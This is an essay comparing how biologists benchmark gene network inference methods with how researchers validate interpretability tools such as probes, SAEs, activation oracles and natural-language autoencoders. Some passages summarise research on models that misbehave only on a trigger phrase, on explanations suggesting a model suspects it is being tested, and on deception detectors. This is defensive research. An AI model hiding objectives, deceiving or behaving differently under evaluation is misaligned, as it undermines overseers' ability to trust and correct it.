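# Lessons from biology's benchmarking disputes for validating interpretability tools

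## Judging a tool when the true answer is unknown

An interpretability tool is a method that reads or changes a neural network's internal state to explain the network's behavior. AI safety researchers hope to use such tools to find alignment-relevant structure, meaning anything inside a model that bears on whether it acts as intended, such as a hidden objective or a representation the model uses to deceive someone. Before anyone relies on a tool for this, someone has to show that it detects such structure when it is present and doesn't report it when it is absent. This is difficult because nobody has a list of the structures in a model to check the tool's results against.

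Computational biologists have faced the same problem for longer. Since the early 2000s they have written programs that infer which genes control which others, and have argued about how to judge these programs when most of the true answers are unknown.

### Gene regulatory networks

A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from it. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA near other genes and raise or lower those genes' expression. A gene regulatory network is the set of links from regulating genes to the genes they regulate.

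Laboratories measure gene expression with DNA microarrays or RNA sequencing, which cover thousands of genes at once. They produce a table with a row for each sample or cell and a column for each gene. An inference program uses this table to score every possible regulator–target pair. *SignifiKANTE*, a 2026 paper on the statistical significance of such links, describes a common method that fits a separate regression for each gene, predicting its expression from that of the candidate transcription factors. The factors that help most with the prediction get the highest scores. Sorting the pairs by score gives a ranked list. *EnsInfer* (Shen, Coruzzi and Shasha, 2023) describes the task as a yes-or-no question of whether the regulator in each pair really influences the target's expression.

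The score measures only statistical association. The expression levels of two genes can rise and fall together because one gene controls the other or because a third controls both. Laboratory experiments can distinguish these cases, but they are expensive, and links differ between tissues, cell types and conditions. No organism has a complete, experimentally validated network. According to *Improving gene regulatory network inference and assessment* (2023), fewer than four bacteria have one that is more than 70% complete.

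### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model turns text into text by way of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that a model computes between the words it receives and the words it produces. The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ updates the vector *h* in two steps:

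*h*′ = *h*(ℓ−1) + Attention(*h*(ℓ−1)), and then *h*(ℓ) = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′).

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Most interpretability tools read from it or write to it.

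A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labeled examples to predict some property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. It outputs a label or a score. High accuracy means the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. For each token, it outputs a short list of features with their strengths. A person or another model then has to name each feature from the texts that activate it most.

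The logit lens multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the matrix that the model applies after its last layer to choose the next token. The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if the computation stopped at that layer. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations as the model generates text. This vector is often the average difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Adding it alters the text, so steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects behavior.

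Two newer tools produce plain English. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In the opening example of *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the other model has learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle names the word when asked about that model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models in which one describes an activation and the other rebuilds it from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs to rebuild activations as closely as possible, and got several short paragraphs for each token.

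### A convincing output and a correct one

In both fields, researchers are looking for structure that exists, but they have no list of correct answers to check their results against. They can't distinguish a true gene link, or a true explanation of why a model did something, from a merely plausible one just by looking at it.

The problem is clearest in tools that write English, because fluent prose is persuasive whether or not it is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs confabulate. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation might name a king whom the text never mentions. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but researchers have no such check for an explanation indicating that the model suspects it is being tested, because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it, the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. They used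 an indirect test instead, and found that such explanations appeared more often on real evaluations than on ordinary user traffic, and less often when they rewrote the evaluations to look more realistic. This is decent evidence that the NLA responds to something relevant, but it doesn't show that any single explanation is correct.

Activation oracles have a subtler weakness. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could, without reporting anything else about the model's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. Even a correct answer produced this way is no evidence that the tool would work when the answer can't be inferred from the text.

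The same problem arises in genomics, where biologists now train neural networks on DNA sequences and use interpretability methods to identify which letters of a sequence drove a prediction. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) ran five such methods on three networks that predict where transcription factors bind. The methods agreed poorly, with an average rank correlation below 0.4 between the importance scores of any two. The researchers also compared the results with a database of binding sites. For one protein with a long, distinctive site, the methods mostly highlighted the right stretch of DNA. For two others, in the network that the paper examines most closely, the stretch highlighted by each method hardly ever overlapped the true site, though good-looking examples were still easy to find.

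That last point matters because most papers rely on examples. The same team used a language model to extract the validation practices of 3,575 genomics papers and checked a sample by hand. About 86% of the papers used a single interpretability method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and most reported one to three successes. Only 2.81% ran a laboratory experiment to check the method's findings.

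### Scoring against an answer key

Ground truth is the correct answer against which researchers score a tool's output. For a real biological system, they usually have only a gold standard, the best available list of answers, which is incomplete and partly wrong. With either one, they can use a handful of measures to judge how good a ranked list is.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate links are true. Precision is the share of reported links that are true, and recall is the share of true links that the tool reported. Both depend on how far down the tool's ranked list one reads. A random ranking has a precision of about 2% at any depth, because 2% of the candidates are true.

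Suppose a tool lists 1,000 links, and the 20 true ones fall at every fifth position in the first 100. The first 50 entries then include 10 true links, so their precision is 20% and their recall is 50%.

Two further measures cover the whole list. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A random ranking gives an AUPR of about the share of candidates that are true, which is 0.02 here.

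| Ranking | True links in first 50 | Precision at 50 | Recall at 50 | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 | 2% | 5% | 0.50 | about 0.02 |
| The tool above | 10 | 20% | 50% | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Four out of five links that a biologist would take from the top of this list are false, even though the AUROC is 0.96. The 900 false links at the bottom are easy to rank low, and they count fully toward the AUROC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warned about this situation, in which true cases are rare, in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. The AUPR of 0.20 is ten times the chance level, although it looks low, so a reader needs to know the chance level to interpret it.

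The gold standard can also mislead, because it may omit real links that no laboratory has confirmed yet. If 10 of the tool's first 50 links are wrongly counted as false for this reason, its precision on those 50 is 40% rather than the measured 20%.

These measures apply directly to probes, which output scores, but an oracle or an NLA outputs prose, which has no such ranking. One solution is to score the person or program that uses the tool. The black-box baseline is how well an investigator does with only a model's inputs and outputs, and uplift is how much better the same investigator does with the tool. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, measured tools this way, by testing whether access to them helped an AI agent predict how an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. They also produced written explanations of each behavior, but did not use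 these as an answer key because they judged many to be compelling but probably still partly wrong.

### Where an answer key can come from

Researchers in both fields have tried similar ways to test tools when the true answer is unknown. The easiest is a simulated benchmark, which uses data generated entirely by a program. The true answer is then known, but tools that succeed on simulated data often do not succeed on real data. Interpretability researchers do something closely similar with small networks that they build or train to carry out a known computation. Semi-synthetic data are real data to which someone has added a known signal, so at least the noise is natural. A model organism here is a language model deliberately trained to have a known and usually undesirable behavior (in biology the phrase means a much-studied species, such as the fruit fly).

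Who runs the test also matters. Developers of a new method usually compare it with its rivals themselves, whereas in a blind challenge the participants submit answers before the organizers reveal the truth. A negative control is a test case that contains nothing to find. A simple baseline shows how much of a tool's success a much cruder method would have matched. Orthogonal validation checks a finding with a different kind of measurement that does not share the tool's sources of error.

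Interpretability researchers have already been asking for most of this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) called for more networks with known ground truth, stress tests to expose illusory explanations, and comparisons with black-box baselines. In late 2026 Barez and colleagues still found no widely accepted standard for evaluating the tools.

### How far the comparison with biology holds

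Inference is hard in cells and neural networks for similar reasons. In both, finding information somewhere does not show that the system uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a parallel with neuroscience. The category of an object that a person is looking at can be decoded from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize it. Probes can likewise decode information from a neural network that the network does not use. Interventions give better evidence but can also mislead, because the rest of the system reacts. When researchers disable one of a language model's attention heads (the units that move information between tokens), later components partly compensate, so an important head can look unimportant.

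Sometimes the data do not determine the answer. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* (2014) examined teams' predictions for five simulated 100-gene networks and identified the true links that all of them missed. Depending on the network, no method could have inferred between 56% and 86% of these links from the data. SAEs raise a related worry because, as Hu and colleagues note, an SAE's features are not the only way to break down a model's activity.

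Interpretability researchers have better access to what they study than biologists do. Sequencing a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, so biologists can't repeat the experiment on the same cell. Anyone who holds a model's weights can record every activation, copy the model, change one number and run it again. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) draws the same contrast between models and brains, which are noisy and only partly accessible.

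The experiments are correspondingly cheap. In Karvonen and colleagues' study of prompt edits, a full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost a dollar or two. In one case, a model misread what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating agent renamed two parameters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened on the activations themselves. They took an NLA's description of a model planning to rhyme with "rabbit", rewrote it to be about a mouse, and converted the difference into a steering vector, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

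Biology still has an advantage over interpretability, because a laboratory can measure, at some expense, whether a transcription factor binds near a gene and whether the gene's expression changes when the factor is missing. No comparable test settles the question that matters most for alignment, which is whether a model "has" an objective. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to test a deception detector, because labeling an example means making claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They consider such claims difficult to make at best, and think that for current language models there may be no fact that decides them.

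Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appears. Barez and colleagues report that a simple linear detector separated triggered inputs from the rest with an AUROC above 0.99. The labels are exact because the experimenters chose the trigger. But Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model is deceiving strategically or merely carrying out a conditioned reflex, and detecting the trigger almost perfectly doesn't settle that question.

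## Simulated data in biology

A simulated benchmark has an exact answer key, which real data lack. Schaffter, Marbach and Floreano point out in *GeneNetWeaver* (2011) that gold standards are incomplete even for well-studied organisms, and that biologists have engineered only a few small networks into living cells. Simulated data are also cheap, quick to make and easy to reproduce. Sławek and Arodź reported in *ENNET* (2013) that simulated data had become the most common test for inference methods.

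The drawback of simulated data is that they come from somebody's model of a cell. A tool can do well on them because it is good at finding regulatory links or because it happens to suit the model.

### How a simulator works

GeneNetWeaver, a simulator written by Schaffter and colleagues, produced the simulated data for three rounds of DREAM, a series of community contests in network inference. Random graphs lack many features of real gene networks, so GeneNetWeaver starts from a piece of the known network of yeast or the bacterium *E. coli*, choosing genes that have more links among themselves than chance would predict.

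Two equations then describe each gene *i*, one for its RNA level *x* and one for its protein level *y*:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *m*ᵢ · *f*ᵢ(*y*) − λᵢ · *x*ᵢ

d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = *r*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ − λ′ᵢ · *y*ᵢ

Here *m* is the gene's maximum transcription rate, *r* is the rate at which the cell makes protein from its RNA, and λ and λ′ are the rates at which RNA and protein break down. The activation *f* is a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) that depends on the levels of the regulating proteins. Once the levels settle, production equals breakdown, so the RNA level is *m* · *f*/λ. To simulate knocking out a gene, the program sets its *m* to zero. The gene's protein then disappears, which changes *f* and therefore the RNA level of each gene it regulates. Many inference methods look for these changes.

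The activation function combines the effects of the regulators. GeneNetWeaver considers every set *S* of regulators that could be bound to the DNA together, calculates the probability of each set from the protein levels, and gives each set an efficiency α between 0 and 1. The activation is the average efficiency, *f* = Σ α(*S*) · Pr(*S*). GeneNetWeaver takes its wiring from biology but draws the α values at random, so the logic that combines the regulators is not based on biology.

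BoolODE, a simulator released in 2020, keeps the same form of equation but takes the α values from a logical rule. Suppose gene X is on when P or Q is present and R is absent. Every set of bound regulators that satisfies the rule gets α = 1 and every other set gets 0, which in the simplest case gives

*f* = (P + Q + PQ) / [(1 + P)(1 + Q)(1 + R)].

With P at 4 and the other two at zero, the gene runs at 80% of its maximum. If R also rises to 4, the gene drops to 16%.

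GeneNetWeaver simulates two kinds of noise. It includes molecular noise in the equations as random terms that grow with the square roots of the production and breakdown rates, so an active gene fluctuates more than a silent one. It then adds measurement noise to represent the errors of the laboratory instrument. For measurement noise, the user can choose a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a log-normal one, or a model of microarray noise.

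To simulate single-cell data, BoolODE's developers treated each run of the equations as the history of one cell and took a single time point from it. They could then imitate dropouts, the false zeros that appear when sequencing misses a gene's RNA. At the 50% setting, for each gene, they took the half of the cells with the lowest expression and gave each of those values a 50% chance of being set to zero.

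Each of these steps involves a guess. Schaffter and colleagues made sure that at least half the genes in each of their test networks regulate some other gene, but in the yeast data that Sławek and Arodź analyzed, only 333 of 5,950 genes (about 6%) were known transcription factors. BoolODE gives all the genes in a dataset the same rates of transcription and breakdown. Its developers considered letting the rates differ from cell to cell, as they may in reality, but the variation obscured the stable cell states the networks were meant to produce. Real cells also regulate genes by means other than transcription factors, such as small RNA molecules, which GeneNetWeaver's equations leave out.

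### BEELINE: the same methods on three kinds of data

BEELINE, a benchmark published in 2020, tests inference methods on easy simulations, then harder ones, then real cells. Its developers ran 12 algorithms on more than 400 simulated datasets, all from BoolODE, and tested the more promising ones on five real datasets. Their main score on the simulated data was the AUPR ratio, which is a method's AUPR divided by the chance level, so a ratio of 1 is no better than guessing.

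The first 300 simulated datasets came from six synthetic networks. Each is a toy design that makes cells develop in a particular pattern, such as a straight line, a cycle, or a path that splits into two or three branches. Most methods did well on the simplest networks. On a long linear one, seven of the 12 methods had a median ratio above 5. The branching networks were harder, and no method reached a median ratio of 2 on the one with three branches. SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE did best overall, and SINCERITIES had the best median on four of the six networks.

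The other 120 datasets came from four curated models that other researchers had published. These are logical descriptions of how biologists believe real developmental processes work, such as the formation of blood cells or of part of the spinal cord. Each model is small, with between 5 and 18 genes. SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE had median ratios close to 1 on all four models. PIDC, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 now led, with ratios above 2.5 on the spinal cord model and near 2 on the blood model. No method did well on every model. On the smallest, which has 14 links among five genes, only four methods beat chance, perhaps because a random guess already does well in so dense a network.

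| Test data | Time information given to the methods | Leading methods | SINCERITIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six synthetic networks | True simulation time | SINCERITIES, SCRIBE, SINGE | Best on four of six |
| Four curated models | Estimated from expression | PIDC, GENIE3, GRNBoost2 | Close to random |
| Five real datasets | Estimated from expression | PIDC, GENIE3, GRNBoost2 | Close to random or worse |

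The second column of the table offers one explanation. Eight of the 12 methods, including the three early leaders, need data on how far each cell has developed. Sequencing doesn't record this, so biologists estimate it from the expression data and call the estimate pseudotime. On the synthetic networks, BEELINE used the true simulation time instead, to test network inference separately from errors in pseudotime. Shuffling the times within a window made most methods less accurate, especially SINCERITIES, SCRIBE and SINGE. PIDC, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 don't use time.

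This is probably only part of the explanation. On the curated models without dropouts, the estimated times correlated highly with the true ones, so the three methods had good time information there. The curated models also differ from the toy networks in that each has several branches. Time-based methods handle branches awkwardly, treating each as a separate line and merging the results. Because the experiment changed the wiring, the branching and the time information together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

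For the real data, the most relevant gold standards came from ChIP-seq, a laboratory technique that finds where a transcription factor binds to DNA, applied to the same or a similar type of cell. The developers used a stricter score, the early precision ratio. This is the precision of a method's top *k* predictions divided by the precision expected by chance, where *k* is the number of links in the gold standard. Against the cell-type-specific binding data, most methods scored close to 1 and none exceeded 1.5.

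Part of that ceiling comes from the share of candidate pairs that were true. In the densest of these gold standards, the share was 58%, so even a perfect ranking would score only about 1.7. In the sparsest, it was 8% and a perfect ranking would score 12.5, so this limit doesn't explain the methods' low scores there. Binding data are also an imperfect answer key, since a factor can bind near a gene without changing its expression. However, the reported scores overstate what a biologist could expect, because the developers had tuned the adjustable methods to score as well as possible on each type of data, which a biologist can't do without an answer key.

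Some findings from the simulations did hold up on real data. PIDC, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 performed best, as they had on the curated models. In the simulations, a very large share of the false links among the top predictions joined two genes that were actually connected through a third. On real data, the methods scored better against a database that includes indirect relationships than against binding data of similar density, which suggests that they made the same mistake there too.

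Other results did not carry over to real data. PPCOR, a method based on partial correlations, was among the best four on both kinds of simulated data but only slightly better than chance on real data. The leading methods produced similar networks on the curated models, but on real data the algorithms' outputs differed substantially.

The real-data comparison is also narrower than it looks. The developers selected only the methods that had scored best on simulated data, then dropped SCRIBE and SINGE because tuning took too long. Of the three methods that led on the toy networks, SINCERITIES is the only one they observed failing on real data.

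### The DREAM3 winner and its noise model

In BEELINE, a simulator supplied information that real experiments lack. A simulator can also favor a tool that makes the same mathematical assumption. The clearest case comes from the DREAM contests.

Yip, Alexander and colleagues (2010), in *Improved Reconstruction of In Silico Gene Regulatory Networks*, describe the method they used to win the DREAM3 network contest at all three network sizes, against fields of 22 to 29 teams. On the first of the 100-gene networks, the winning AUPR was 0.69 and the runner-up's was 0.21, according to Sławek and Arodź.

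Most of the success came from a simple comparison between each gene's normal expression and its expression after another gene was deleted. The method assumes that each measurement is the true value plus Gaussian noise with the same spread, σ, for every gene. The probability of seeing a deviation of at least *d* by chance is then 2[1 − Φ(|*d*|/σ)], where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smaller this probability, the more likely it is that the deleted gene regulates the other.

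Estimating σ requires knowing which genes the deletion didn't affect, which is what the method is meant to determine. Yip and colleagues solved this by starting with a rough guess, setting aside all pairs whose deviation had a probability below 0.05, re-estimating σ and the normal levels from the remaining pairs, and repeating. On the five 100-gene networks, this procedure rated 2,636 predicted links as more than 99% certain, and these included 886 of the 1,350 true links. The team also built elaborate models of how expression changes over time, which used nearly all the computing time but contributed much less than this procedure.

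The noise assumption was correct for DREAM3. The organizers' report, *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models*, confirms that they added a small amount of Gaussian noise to the simulated values. A year later, according to *DREAM4*, a paper by participants in that round, the organizers made the noise proportional to a gene's expression level, as in real microarray data. Sławek and Arodź report that the DREAM3 winner's method ranked seventh that year.

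The change could hurt the method, which gives equal deviations the same score whatever the gene's normal level. Suppose the method has estimated σ at 0.05, so it treats any deviation of 0.1 as a fairly convincing two standard deviations. If the noise is really 10% of expression, a gene whose normal level is 1 will move by 0.1 or more about a third of the time without any regulation. For a gene whose normal level is 0.2, the same deviation is five standard deviations and almost certainly real.

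Still, the evidence that noise caused the fall is circumstantial. Sławek and Arodź present this explanation as a belief based on analysis of the later contests, and DREAM4 also had new networks and a different set of competitors. A cleaner test would keep the DREAM3 networks and change only the noise. Yip and colleagues had noted that some noise models use a separate error for each gene, and they expected such a model to improve their method if control experiments were available to fit it.

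### How realistic are the simulators?

One response is to make simulated data more like real data and measure how similar they are. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for single-cell sequencing, where most simulators now fit a statistical distribution to a real dataset and draw new cells from it, instead of starting from equations for each gene.

SimBench, a 2021 benchmark, tested 12 such simulators on 35 real datasets. It split each dataset in two, fitted each simulator to one part and compared the simulated cells with the other. The comparison covered 13 properties, including simple ones, such as the share of zeros in each cell, and relationships, such as how a gene's variance depends on its mean or how strongly genes correlate. For each property, SimBench measured how far the simulated distribution was from the real one.

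No simulator was best on every measure. Almost all reproduced simple properties, such as the share of zeros per cell, fairly well, but most did worse on relationships such as that between mean and variance. This is a particular concern for network inference, which relies on the relationships between genes, because a simulated dataset can match a real one gene by gene and still have the wrong correlations.

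SimBench also measured how well simulators preserve biological signal, for example the share of genes whose expression differs between two groups of cells. Four of the 12 simulators consistently produced almost no such genes, whatever the share in the real data. Two others, scDesign and zingeR, preserved the signal well, although they were not the best at matching the data's general properties. Both were built for planning and testing studies of differential expression, which need this signal. For several simulators, nobody could check whether the right genes carried the signal, because the simulated genes had names like "gene 1" and no connection to the originals.

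Duo, Li and colleagues (2024) extended this to 49 simulators and 152 datasets in *Systematic evaluation with practical guidelines for single-cell and spatially resolved transcriptomics data*, and again found none that was best on all criteria. Some of the fastest could not generate realistic data. Several captured the behavior of genes well but that of cells poorly, and only a few reproduced the correlations between cells. Duo and colleagues also tested whether simulators could produce specific kinds of ground truth, such as cell groups, batches and developmental paths. Earlier comparisons had tested only some of these. One by Crowell and colleagues, for example, considered only batches and clusters.

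These studies can rule out a simulator, but a good realism score doesn't show that the simulator will rank analysis tools correctly. That depends on whether the simulator reproduces the properties that make one tool better than another, and nobody knows in advance which of the 13 or 15 those are. The direct check is to rank the same tools on simulated and real data and compare the rankings.

### Simulated and real rankings in cancer research

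Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer*, did this for a related problem. A biomarker is a measurable feature of a tumor, such as a mutation, that helps doctors predict survival or choose a drug. They compared 20 programs that search for biomarkers in several types of molecular data at once. Eight of the programs used conventional statistics or machine learning, and 12 used deep neural networks.

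The five real-data tasks came from a large public collection of tumor samples and used biomarkers with the strongest level of clinical evidence as the gold standard. The simulated data came from a program that uses real tumors as its statistical reference and shifts the average value of selected features between two groups of patients. The tools have to find the shifted features.

On the real data, two neural networks that incorporate knowledge of biological pathways did best. DeePathNet placed at least one known biomarker in its top ten in 44 of 90 runs on survival tasks, and DeepKEGG did so in 42. Three statistical programs, MCIA, MOFA and DPM, never did so in 150 runs across all five tasks. On the simulated data, these three did much better, while DeePathNet and DeepKEGG became less competitive.

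DIABLO, a statistical program, did well on both the simulated and the real data, and three neural networks that judge a feature by removing it and watching the effect did badly on both. The amount a program's ranking varied between subsets of patients also carried over better than its accuracy. But Li and colleagues found more discrepancies than agreements. They conclude that the simulation favored simpler methods because its signal was cleaner than a real tumor's and lacked the complicated dependencies between types of data.

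That is plausible, but the real-data ranking also has weaknesses. The gold standards contained at most 14 biomarkers, and one task had only one. DeePathNet ranks only the genes in its pathway database, and such databases probably favor the same well-studied cancer genes that doctors have had time to validate as biomarkers. Li and colleagues also judged the real rankings mainly by their top positions, since most true biomarkers are unknown, but used measures such as AUROC on the simulated data. A method can have a high AUROC and still rank few true biomarkers in its top ten. So the study gives good evidence that simulated and real benchmarks disagree, but weaker evidence that the real benchmark is right when they do.

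### Inflated scores, reversed rankings and shared assumptions

A simulated benchmark can fail in three ways, which call for different responses.

Of the problems with simulated data, inflated scores do the least harm, because a biologist who only wants to choose a method can still pick the best one if every method scores too high by a similar amount. PIDC, GENIE3 and GRNBoost2 were the right choice in BEELINE even though their scores on curated models overstated how well they would do against binding data. Sławek and Arodź saw the same gap in DREAM5, where every method did better on the simulated network than on the real ones. The inflation matters when someone needs the score itself, for instance to decide how many predicted links are worth testing in the laboratory.

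If a benchmark reverses the ranking of tools, people who rely on it will choose the wrong one, even if they discount all the scores. Nobody can detect the reversal from that simulation alone. A biologist who had only BEELINE's synthetic networks would have picked SINCERITIES, and 300 more datasets of the same kind would have made that choice look safer. A second, differently designed set of simulations exposed the problem before any real data came in. This check takes little effort and is possible even where no gold standard exists.

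An assumption shared by the simulator and the tool can cause either of the other two problems. The benchmark then measures only how well the tool works when that assumption is true. *Guidelines for benchmarking of optimization-based approaches for fitting mathematical models* (Kreutz, 2019) describes this as normal in a neighboring field, where researchers fit equations to data from cells. They usually generate the test data from the same equations they fit, so the model always matches the data. Real models are often wrong, and biologists need the fitting procedure to work on those too, because otherwise a bad fit might mean either that the model is wrong or that the procedure failed. The usual simulated data never test this. Researchers can find shared assumptions by listing what the tool takes for granted and violating each item in the simulator, one at a time.

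### The case for simulation

Methodologists have nonetheless not given up simulation. In *Access to ground truth at unconstrained size makes simulated data as indispensable*, Sandve and Greiff (2022) opposed the journal *Bioinformatics*' requirement that papers on new methods include "actual biological data". They consider the rule potentially counterproductive because in most areas the available experimental data are too scarce and too poorly labeled for a rigorous test.

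They object to relying on experimental data for three reasons. Many datasets are so small that the uncertainty in a method's score exceeds the differences between competing methods. Often only one dataset of a given kind exists, so nobody can test how a method performs when conditions change. And real data may contain accidental correlations from poor study design, which the best-scoring method may be exploiting. A simulator can produce as much data as needed, with the correct answers fully known. Skeptical readers can also generate fresh data, rerun the method and see whether the published score came from luck or from tuning to one dataset.

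The DREAM3 case shows the limits of that last argument. Fresh data from the same simulator would have had the same Gaussian noise, so the winner would have won again. A reader would have had to change the simulator's assumptions, as Sandve and Greiff recommend, and guess that the noise was the one to change.

They add that simulated data are only meaningful if they reflect the biology that matters to the method. Where experimental data are scarce, they want authors to argue explicitly that the simulations meet this condition, from known mechanisms or by calibrating the simulator against experiments. They accept that nothing is better than good experimental data, where enough exist, for showing that a method can handle real signals and noise. In their terms, experimental data can establish validity, and simulated data establish reliability, meaning that a reported performance is representative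 and that others can reproduce it. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) draws a similar distinction by comparing simulations to laboratory and animal studies, and tests on many real datasets to clinical trials.

Sandve and Greiff can hardly think of a good reason to leave simulation out. A developer always has some assumptions in mind, and a method that fails on data generated from those assumptions has a bug or a basic flaw. This is a strong argument for requiring simulation, but it doesn't show that a method that passes will work on real cells, or that the best method in a simulation will be the best in practice, and Sandve and Greiff don't claim that it does.

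Simulation can also show what kinds of errors a method makes, a use that doesn't depend on rankings. Because Schaffter and colleagues knew every link in their networks, they could sort each method's errors by the pattern of links around them. GENIE3 and two methods based on mutual information (a general measure of statistical dependence) tended to predict a false link between two genes that share a regulator. Three other methods, including the DREAM3 winner's, tended to predict a false link from the first gene to the third in a chain. This analysis works poorly with an incomplete gold standard, because some of the apparent errors are real links.

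## Simulated data in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers also build test cases for which they know the complete answer. Some build a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that carries out a known algorithm, and test whether a tool finds the algorithm's parts. Others generate artificial activations directly from known features, without a network, and test whether a tool recovers those features. In both tests, as in biology, a tool may score well because it was built on the same assumptions as the simulation.

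### Transformers that carry out a known algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. An operation that changes the value at each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that averages values over selected positions becomes an attention head.

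One program compiled with Tracr computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". An MLP first marks each token 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position, so the input x, a, c, x gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer. Tracr reserves separate dimensions for every variable, so a researcher knows exactly where each variable is stored.

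Tracr models are tidier than any trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *InterpBench* that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero and that none of its features overlap. They therefore trained 86 transformers to carry out known circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr and one from earlier research on a real language model.

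To train a network, Gupta and colleagues run it on one input but replace one component's activation with the value it would have on another input. They make the same swap to the matching variable in the original program. Training pushes the two outputs to agree, which forces the component to hold that variable. An older version of the method swapped only the components that had a counterpart in the program, so the other components could still contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped one of those other components. They trained their 16 main models until every swap in the validation data gave the right result.

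They then ran five circuit-discovery methods on these models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, had not shown which of the two was better.

But Gupta and colleagues also found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to a perfect score. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, unlike ACDC, so part of ACDC's lead may come from how the test models were made, much as the DREAM3 winner benefited from the simulator's noise. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, since one gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

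Gupta and colleagues note that their ground-truth circuits may also not be entirely correct. When they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit affected the output, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

Each InterpBench model performs a single small task, and Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because the models have too few features. They consider the benchmark a minimum requirement and argue that a method that fails on these models will not give faithful results on large ones. The models' small gradients weaken that argument, because they could make a method fail for a reason that doesn't apply to an ordinary network.

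Other researchers have since extended the collection. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 such circuits, with 163 labeled components, to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does. The variety of tasks makes it less likely that an agent has memorized the answer from published work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more candidates, and only 8 of the resulting models passed its check.

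### Activations built from known features

Most research on SAEs assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept a network represents has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation is then roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. Since only a few concepts are present at a time, a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. They use the word "latents" for the features an SAE learns, to distinguish them from the network's true features.

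In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a simulator based on this hypothesis. The standard version places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

1. **Directions.** Every feature *i* gets a random direction *d*ᵢ of length 1, and the program then pushes the directions apart as far as it can. Some overlap remains. On average, a feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbor is about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.
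2. **Firing.** For each new activation, the program draws a normally distributed random number for every feature, and the feature fires if the number exceeds a threshold. Firing rates run from 40% for the most common features (a threshold of 0.25) down to 0.05% for the rarest (3.29). The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
3. **Hierarchy.** Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and at most one of four siblings can fire at once. The program raises the children's initial rates to make up for this. If a parent fires 10% of the time and its child should fire 2% of the time, the child's initial rate has to be at least 20%.
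4. **Strength.** A feature that fires gets a strength *c*ᵢ, typically between 4 and 5, and a child's strength also scales with its parent's. All other features get 0.
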